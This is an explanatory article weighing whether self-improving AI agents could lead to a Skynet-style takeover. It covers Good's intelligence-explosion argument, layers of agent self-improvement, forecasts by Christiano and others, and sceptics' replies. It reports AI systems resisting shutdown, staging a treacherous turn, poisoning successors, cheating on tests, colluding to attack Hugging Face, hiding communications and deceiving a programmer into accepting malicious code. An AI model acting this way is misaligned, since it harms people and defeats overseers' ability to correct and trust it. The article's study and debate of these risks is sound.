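# Could self-improving AI agents lead to a Skynet-style takeover? The arguments on each side

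## What Skynet is and what it means for an AI agent to improve itself

Skynet is the military computer system in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers and tries to exterminate humanity. People use its name as shorthand for any AI system that escapes human control, and they now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or other programs. Companies now have their agents work on AI itself, including the agents' own tools and the models that will replace them. People disagree about whether this could end in a Skynet-style takeover, in which an AI system, through its own actions, gains lasting control over people against their will. Such a takeover would not require consciousness or humanoid robots. The term does not cover a government or company that uses obedient AI to seize power.

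### Skynet in the films

In *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the American nuclear forces. Congress funds Skynet after Cyberdyne's computers fly the country's stealth bombers without crews or mistakes. The system goes online on 4 August 1997, and "human decisions are removed from strategic defense" (quoted in Filmsite's *Terminator 2*). It learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires nuclear missiles at Russia because it expects Russia to fire back at the United States. Russia does, and the war kills three billion people. An army of machines then hunts the survivors until a human resistance under John Connor destroys Skynet's defence grid in 2029. As a last effort, Skynet sends robots called Terminators back in time to kill Connor or his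 mother.

Self-improvement plays a small part in this plot. Skynet learns for twenty-five days, but human engineers designed it and a government armed it. The closest the films come to a machine building its own successor is accidental. Skynet sends a Terminator back in time, and Cyberdyne's engineers copy their crucial processor from its wreck.

Later films changed the machine more than the story. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet spreads through the internet as a virus and runs on thousands of servers, so the heroes find no central computer to destroy. *Terminator Genisys* (2015) turns it into an operating system that links people's devices, and in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) a cyberwarfare system called Legion replaces it. The distributed version is closer to present technology, since an AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy to another machine.

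### What changes when an agent improves itself

In February, the user normalocity (2026) opened a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News of Jeff Lunt's article *Self-improving software won't produce Skynet*. Lunt described a coding agent that, as a last step after its code works, reflects on what has changed and updates the project's documents. The next session can then start from a summary instead of working out the whole program again. Lunt called this kind of self-improvement "far more pragmatic and much less dangerous", and wrote that the agent has no "secret plan to take over the world".

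A commenter called selridge disagreed with Lunt, arguing that better documents help an agent on one project but don't change the agent itself. For selridge, self-improvement happens when laboratories use the agent to improve the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Another commenter, normalocity, answered that the article claimed only that the software improves and that the agent performs better as a result, not that the agent changes. Still unconvinced, selridge pointed out that a model does not learn what it reads in a session. The text can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation, and it is lost when the session ends unless someone has written it down.

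Each side had a point, because "the agent" can mean several things. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving agents, write an agent at version k as

Aₖ = (Mₖ, Hₖ; Eₖ)

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment in which the agent works. One round of improvement is then

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever the round changes, Φ is the feedback on how well the current version does, and I is the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, tests them and keeps some. In Lunt's loop, X is a set of documents, while the model M and the improver I stay the same. His reassurance is reasonable for that loop, but it does not apply to a laboratory that uses the loop to change M or I.

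The outermost layer is notes and memory, including project documents like Lunt's. Liu and colleagues describe another example, ReasoningBank, which draws guidance from an agent's successes and failures and supplies it to later attempts. Such notes last as long as their files do. They make the next task easier if the agent finds and uses them, but a growing store also accumulates duplicates and outdated advice.

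An agent can also rewrite its own standing instructions. Agents that run on the OpenClaw software have a file called SOUL.md, which describes how they should behave. In normalocity's thread, the commenter josephg recalled an agent that had added "Don't stand down" to its file and later published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project. josephg thought the edit "almost certainly" contributed. Such an edit persists because the agent rereads the file in later sessions, and it can affect the agent's further edits to the file. Promptbreeder, a research system in the survey, uses this effect deliberately by evolving both the prompts for a task and the prompts it uses to rewrite them.

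Changes to the harness have broader effects because they alter the program that runs the agent. A system called SICA tests versions of its own agent code and archives them as starting points for further edits. Another system, STOP, runs a code-improving program on that program's own code. These changes carry over to every session that uses the new harness, and when an agent edits its own editing tool, the next edit may be easier. The underlying model does not change, however, and Liu and colleagues caution that a revised harness helps only if the model can make use of it.

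A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Developers first set them in pretraining, when the model learns from large amounts of text, and then adjust them in post-training, the later stages that shape how it behaves. A model can supply some of its own training material. In a method called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and further training on the reasoning that led to correct answers adjusts its weights. These changes persist in every copy of the updated model, whatever harness surrounds it. Changing the weights also costs more than editing a file, because training takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems.

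The deepest layer is the design of a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents doing parts of that job. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two or three days. Repairs like this speed up work on the next model, but people still decide what that model should be. A successor that also took over those decisions would improve every outer layer at once, since a better model can write better notes, instructions and harness code.

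The layers also differ in generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. An agent can rewrite a notes file in seconds, while training and testing a new leading model takes months. The fastest changes are therefore mostly shallow for now.

### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea that a machine might improve machines is much older than AI agents. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to it in 1949, when he argued that above some critical level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves. The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1965 paper. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage that most later writing draws on. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as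 one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

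Quotations often stop there, as in a Gizmodo article on Good, but in the 1965 paper the sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. In organism.earth's collection of his quotes, Good also says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In another quote, he calls it "more probable than not" that one would exist within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

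The weak point of the argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine's ability to design a better machine does not guarantee that each improvement will be as large as the last or come as quickly. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher David Chalmers for the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the thesis is false, machines can keep designing better successors, but with ever smaller gains.

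The newer term for the process is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems in ways that make further improvements easier to achieve. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating rise in AI ability that RSI might cause, though RSI can happen without one. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the 2000s and 2010s. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the work, classifies the types of self-improving software and examines the limits that computation places on them.

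Definitions of RSI still vary. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes, "We are not there yet". Liu and colleagues use a broader definition. They ask whether the improver itself has improved, and they stress that a better agent is not automatically a better improver. Two experiments in their survey tested this. The MetaRSI-v1 experiment continued the same system on equal budgets with an updated improver and with the old one. In the second round, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the old one 4.9. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gain per round shrank in both cases. In the AIDE² experiment, a research agent that the system had discovered competed with the original improver from the same starting point. After three runs of 50 steps each, they scored about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to call.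 By the broader definition, RSI already exists on a small scale, but neither experiment showed explosive improvement.

### Four steps from self-improvement to Skynet

The claim that self-improving agents could bring about a Skynet-style takeover has four steps: improvement compounds, the system's aims conflict with ours, it has the means to prevail, and nobody stops it in time. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). That figure excludes other routes to a takeover. The films skip most of the first step because Skynet already controls nuclear weapons and so has little need to become more intelligent.

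Yudkowsky illustrates compounding with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to shut it down. If a small share of the neutrons had not been delayed, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, but it separates the return on each round from the time each round takes, and both also matter in growth models of AI.

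A conflict of aims needs no awakening of the kind the films show. The general term is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. A familiar small case is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was then called, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and located the danger in indifference: people need scarce resources to survive, and AI systems may put the same resources to other uses. Resources are an example of an instrumental goal, something useful for almost any aim. Staying switched on is another. In the Hacker News thread the commenter voidUpdate applied this to Skynet itself, arguing that a military system with orders to stay on would treat anyone reaching for the switch as an obstacle. Nobody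 wants a machine they cannot turn off, normalocity objected, and current systems show no sign of a survival instinct. The objection weakens the film's version more than voidUpdate's, which needs only a badly chosen instruction. (Another commenter worried that models already know from the films what "produce Skynet" means.)

The Pentagon gave Skynet its means. An agent today has whatever access its users grant, and normalocity blamed the SOUL.md incident on people combining an agent that could edit itself with almost unlimited permissions. Permissions also make an agent useful, as the commenter insane_dreamer pointed out, so users and companies have a continuing reason to grant more of them, even though the obvious remedy is to grant fewer. A system could also try to gain means that nobody gave it, for instance by stealing computing power.

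In the films, the operators try to switch Skynet off too late, and many people's first answer to the whole worry is that someone would pull the plug sooner. Good had considered this answer by 1970. In a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, picking older men who do not fear for their jobs and advising that they receive good pay. Unlike Skynet, which fires missiles to protect itself, Good's machine later replaces its operators with robots so that nobody can switch it off.

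## The case that self-improvement could end in takeover

People who fear a takeover argue that all four steps could follow from ordinary engineering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares also contributed to a shorter statement, *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025). *The Problem* argues that AI ability will not stop at the human level, and that superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Bensinger and colleagues expect that building it with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction, though they think a sufficiently aggressive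 policy response could prevent this.

People who make this case cite the board game Go as part of their evidence that AI ability will not stop at the human level. Within a year, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example proves little about war or politics, but it does suggest that progress is unlikely to stop at the human level.

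### Why a machine would resist being switched off

Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep an online service running. The system predicts where each available action would lead and picks the one with the longest expected running time. Its operators have a stop button, and the system estimates a 10 per cent chance that they will press it and take the service down. Disabling the button removes that risk. If V is the value of reaching the goal, p the chance of shutdown and c the cost of interfering, including the danger of discovery, then interference pays whenever

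pV > c

The inequality holds for any goal that a shutdown would defeat. Fear, hatred and consciousness appear nowhere in it.

The obvious fixes create new problems. If the designers penalize the system for touching the button, it can still gain by talking its operators out of pressing it. If the designers reward it for shutting down, it can gain by provoking the operators to press the button. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined such fixes in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that met all their requirements. One requirement was that any successor the system builds should also be willing to shut down.

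Staying switched on is only one instrumental goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems of many designs would also tend to gather resources, protect their goals from change and improve themselves, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Self-improvement is an instrumental goal because a more capable system is better at reaching almost any goal. Bostrom added that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily have kinder aims.

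A version of the argument applies to reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards an agent for good results. In a March talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) argued that training for long-term reward gives an agent an incentive to secure complete control over its reward, if it can do so confidently, so that people can no longer intervene. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares described very smart systems that rearrange the world for their own strange ends, so that "we die as a side effect".

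Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is too weak to win, because cooperation serves it best, and stops once it is strong enough. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good aims, especially as current systems can recognise some tests and adjust to them, a point Christiano made in a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This idea makes the argument for takeover harder to refute, because a safe system and a patient dangerous one would both pass the tests, but it does not make a dangerous system more likely.

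### What self-improvement adds

The argument so far would also apply to a system that never changes. Self-improvement makes errors harder to catch and makes the systems that contain them more capable. The most prominent recent statement of this danger is a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote it with others including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Dawn Song signed as a Berkeley researcher but is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

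The paper describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that add to it further. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and a model uses about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on a research task that would take a person an eight-hour day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. It also counts copies that might duplicate each other's work, so useful research would grow by less than the headcount.

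A faster self-improvement loop leaves people less time to notice mistakes. An eight-week safety review finishes in good time if a new generation of the system arrives every six months, but if one arrives every two weeks, the reviewed system is four generations out of date by the time the review ends. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that self-improvement may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so the danger depends on whether capabilities or safety research advances faster.

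Errors could also pass from one generation to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. As people did less of the research, they would be less likely to catch this, because they would have less opportunity to check the work and would lose the expertise to do so. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025, turns this possibility into a story. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of agents to speed up work on the next. Its staff catch one generation, Agent-4, working against them, but the leadership presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. The AI systems build a robot economy and eventually kill humanity with biological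 weapons. In an alternative ending, the company slows down, moves to systems whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

The story depends on Agent-4 solving the alignment problem, which its makers failed to solve. Agent-4 needs a successor that shares its aims, but a more capable system that it does not fully understand might have different ones. By Omohundro's own reasoning, a system that protects its goals could refuse to build a successor that might not share them. Misaligned systems might therefore slow self-improvement, at least until they knew how to align their successors.

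Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the widening gap in ability. In their book's story, an AI called Sable gradually comes to think in something like another language, as different from its old one as the language of science is from folk theory, and guardrails that look for dangerous thoughts fail to recognise them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) that the takeover in the story nevertheless uses fairly mundane methods that people can follow. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares chose these methods to keep the story accessible and convincing.

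### Christiano's forecast

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto with an unusually short timetable, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

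His estimates depend on how fast companies develop AI. If they move as rapidly as possible, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip". Days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. He gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year on the current path. In a remark quoted by Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, he also mentioned a 20 per cent chance of a broader event, in which misaligned AI disrupts people's normal lives within a year, whether by killing or enslaving them or through collateral damage.

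If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, then a takeover risk above 10 per cent and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply a more than 30 per cent chance that superintelligence, once it exists, takes control. Someone who accepted a figure of 30 per cent but gave superintelligence only a 3 per cent chance of arriving that year would put the risk at about 1 per cent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on timing, and Christiano has changed his view of the timing. In an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he gave very powerful AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. His reasons for changing his view included hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

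Other well-informed people also expect rapid progress, though they disagree on the odds. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or higher. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. These estimates concern how soon AI might become very capable, and someone could share them and still think a takeover unlikely.

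Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. According to Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, he and Hinton both argue that training rewards a system for high scores instead of making it want to help. Christiano doubts that governments could simply reassert control. In the lecture that Gibbs covered, he said a capable system could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might be unable to tell whether AI itself was causing a crisis or a government or company was abusing the AI. The system would not need a robot army at the start, but it would need to understand and manipulate a political crisis better than the people in it.

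### Who would build such a thing?

Wilkins thinks Christiano's position at OpenAI undermines his warning, and compares him to Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2* whose work leads to Skynet, if Dyson had learned what was coming and kept going to the office. Many people inside the industry face a similar charge. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade.

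The usual explanation is a race, in which a company that stops gives up its profits and influence, and the danger remains if its rivals continue. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Governments have similar incentives. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. Safety measures can also be a handicap. Cohen lists several ways to remove an agent's incentive to seize control, such as training it to imitate people or to care only about the near future, but all appear to make it less capable. Christiano adds that a company with weak security cannot safely slow down, because a rival could steal its models and race ahead.

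At a safety meeting in October 2026, some people described this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. Others disagreed, so Conitzer worked out when the description fits. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. Each player gets a benefit of 1 from its own RSI and none from the other's. Each RSI process also causes expected damage r to each player, and Conitzer at first assumes that the damage adds up. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

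| | B starts RSI | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts RSI** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A refrains** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r whatever B does. If B starts, A's payoff goes from −r to 1 − 2r, and if B refrains, it goes from 0 to 1 − r. Both players therefore start whenever r is below 1, and each gets 1 − 2r. When r is above 1/2, that is less than the 0 each would get if both refrained, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. At r = 3/4, both start and each loses 1/2. At r = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2, so there is no dilemma. At r = 3/2, a player who starts hurts itself as well as the other, so both should refrain.

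The result changes if a second RSI process adds no danger, perhaps because either every such process would end in disaster or none would. Only the top-left cell changes, to 1 − r for each player, but the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears for every value of r. If r is below 1, both players start and both benefit. If r is above 1, each should refrain as long as the other does. But if one starts, the other should too, because the damage will come anyway and starting at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles regardless, the other might as well enjoy some too.

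Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between these extremes. If a second process adds a fraction s of the first one's damage, the Prisoner's Dilemma covers values of r from 1/(1 + s) to 1. With s = 1/2, that range begins at 2/3 instead of 1/2. An agreement would need inspections and penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by cheating even when it trusts the other. In a Stag Hunt, each side keeps to the agreement if it is confident that the other will.

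The game gives both players the same r, but real developers disagree about the risk, which makes the race harder to stop. A single optimist who believes r is below 1 will start, and if the risks are not additive, even a player who believes r is above 1 then has a reason to follow. The race argument can therefore explain why people who fear a disaster might help cause it, but it doesn't show that the disaster is likely, because r is an assumption of the game and nobody knows its value.

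### Which premises are argued for and which are assumed

The claim that greater intelligence brings control has weaker support than its advocates often suggest. Hinton argues that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones, as Field reported. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a review last revised in 2023, replies that intelligence in animals does not generally go with dominance, and that people have not generally lost power by owning software that far outperforms them at its task. The review still finds a substantial risk overall. It calls the argument from powerful agents with bad goals the most suggestive one, "though not watertight", and says that the likelihood depends heavily on how probable a reader already thought such disasters were.

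The claim about wrong goals contains two claims that need separate support. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but spoke for himself, reconstructs the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The first claim is that training leaves AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour. The second is that people would find the world that best satisfies those drives basically worthless, and that a superintelligence could bring it about. The first has a good argument behind it, since developers select for behaviour and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. The second goes much further, because a system could have some odd aims and still care enough about people to leave them a good future. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed on this point in their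 debate, including on how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

The stop-button example itself assumes that the system compares possible futures and acts to bring about the one it ranks highest. Critics object that this assumes the danger from the start, since a model that answers a question and then stops has no remaining goal that a shutdown would interfere with. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, replies that an AI system can "aim" at a result without humanlike motives, in the way a chess program aims at checkmate by choosing moves that lead there. People will want such systems because they want assistants that find unexpected ways to reach a goal, such as getting a great television for a great price. Companies now sell agents that do this kind of work, so goal-directedness is no longer much of an assumption for single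 tasks.

The chess program also shows the limit of that reply. It aims at checkmate but never defends its power cable, because it chooses only among moves on the board. An agent that controls the computer it runs on may be able to interfere with its off switch. It would still need an aim that outlasts its task, since an agent whose only goal is to finish a report by five o'clock gains nothing from staying on after that. A lasting takeover requires aims that persist for months or years and carry over from one model to its successor. Training agents on longer projects, including work on their own successors, might produce such aims, but proponents of the takeover argument mostly assume that it will.

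## The case that it will not

Sceptics see no reason why an AI system would develop lasting aims unless people put them there. Some also doubt the other steps to a takeover, and others object to the language people use to describe the danger. A few of their arguments depend on facts about AI that have changed since they wrote.

### A machine without a will

In the 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator," the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors, who were often violent and whose intelligence helped them gain rank and produce offspring. Natural selection also gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people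 set. Even in nature, intelligence and the drive to dominate do not always go together. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in close groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The writer Michael Shermer quoted him in the Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

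Bostrom would accept much of this, since he too thinks intelligence does not supply its own goals. His argument requires only a task that a shutdown would interrupt, not a drive to dominate. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib gives a small example of survival behaviour that did not come from evolution. Researchers trained programs to play video games and penalised them for getting killed. The programs found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they would have lost. They had no instinct to survive, but the scoring favoured avoiding the "game over" screen.

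Zador and LeCun's argument is weaker where it assumes that people can set the goals. In another experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. The researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It had learned to value the keys themselves, so it still collected all of them before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half.

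Newer models also do things that nobody intended, though these seldom look like ambition. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, reports that AI agents commonly cheat on very difficult tasks and don't make the cheating clear in their results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, and says it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour. Zador and LeCun are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate. But a system could still resist people for a more ordinary reason, such as a badly chosen score.

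### A long chain of "ifs"

The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in 2014, in a passage Shermer quotes, that a disaster would require a series of events. People would first have to build an AI equal to a human. The AI would have to fully understand how it works, then improve itself into a superintelligence, and start to consume resources, by accident or out of malice. People would also have to fail to switch it off. Winfield concluded that "the risk, while not impossible, is improbable".

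Suppose each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance. If they are independent, like tosses of a coin, the chance of all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. But the steps may have a common cause. AI research might turn out to be easy for machines, for instance, and a system that finds it easy would improve faster and might also be harder to switch off. Say there is an even chance that this is so, and that each step then has a 90 per cent chance, against 10 per cent if it is not. Each step taken alone still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of all five becomes

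½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

which is about ten times as high. Dependence can also lower the figure. If an AI that fully understood itself could explain its workings to its operators, the second step would make the fifth less likely. The low figure therefore comes from the assumption of independence as much as from the number of "ifs".

Winfield's 3 per cent estimate also changes as events unfold. Once the first three steps have happened, the chance of the remaining two is 25 per cent. A disaster does not need every step on his list, either. Engineers already improve models that nobody fully understands, so an AI might do the same, and removing the step that requires full understanding doubles the original figure to 6 per cent. The calculation also covers only one attempt. If twenty successive systems each carried an independent 3 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be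 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent.

The sceptics' case is stronger against a prediction with a deadline, because every step must then happen in time. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that nobody needed to worry about that scenario, although he thinks AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

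The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that people would get many chances to correct a dangerous AI, unlike in the films, where they get only one attempt with Skynet. He accepts Bostrom's case that people could do little once a superintelligence had formed the goal of killing them, but says Bostrom does not show that AI progress is likely to produce one with that goal. Agar expects the ability to plan and act to develop gradually. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human *Jeopardy!* players in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agents this clumsy would reveal bad aims early. If a cancer-research machine decided to give people cancer, for example, it might start by advising everyone nearby to smoke and use sunbeds, and its engineers would correct it.

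Much of this depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts. Agents can now plan a trip, and a fast self-improvement loop would leave fewer chances for correction. Agar also expected programmers to rewrite "any offending lines of code", but a present-day model's aims depend on billions of weights that nobody can yet read reliably, rather than on lines of code. Engineers can correct only the bad behaviour they see, so correction would not help against Bostrom's treacherous turn.

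Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, relied on Winfield's last "if" when he asked, in a remark Shermer quotes, whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. The evidence from recent incidents is mixed. The technology writer Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where an agent under test invented several identities and used them to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off an alert. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without telling the public.

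### "Rogue" and "self"

Moody nevertheless objects to the word "rogue", which he calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. Responsibility is surely one of those issues. The word makes it easy to forget that in each incident an organisation chose the task, supplied the tools and failed to contain the agents.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suspects that the fear is a projection. He told Stone (2025) for *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* that people who imagine AI turning on humanity are attributing to it the values of start-up founders, including "a growth-at-all-costs, scorched-earth approach to competition". The linguist Emily Bender told Stone that people imagine a mind behind a chatbot's fluent sentences when "there's no 'I' inside of this".

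Chiang may well be right about where the fear comes from, but the fear could still be justified. Bengio told Stone that an AI system doesn't need to be self-aware to be an existential threat. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, thinks models may behave badly in some tests because they are imitating villains from their training data, but she asks what difference that would make to the people they harm.

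Moody also finds the human words hard to avoid. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate some 1,200 agents from one another during a cybersecurity test, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked the site together. They were looking for a general way to cheat on the test. Some put their own tasks at risk so that the group could learn something, often after other agents had pressed them to. "Rogue" is a poor word for agents that were trying to score well on a test, but "tool" also fails to describe them, because they recruited one another.

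In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every improvement loop needs a signal that shows which changes are better, which replaces a person's judgement. Good signals exist for coding and mathematics, where a program can check a model's answers and further training can favour the kind of text that led to correct ones. It is much harder to check automatically whether a research question was worth asking. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. Agents that are copies of one model are prone to this kind of feedback because they all had the same training.

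This objection is better than the one about "rogue" because it yields a prediction, which is that AI should improve fastest where a program can mark the answers. But it does not show that improvement will stop, because a laboratory's loop is open to new data, experimental results and staff decisions. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe could start in such a loop, even if it has no single "self", only a company and its models improving together.

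### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Salib argues that if a more capable system with different aims threatens people, it also threatens the less capable AI that creates it. He concludes that a sensible AI would not want to improve itself, for much the same reasons that people have for not building such a system.

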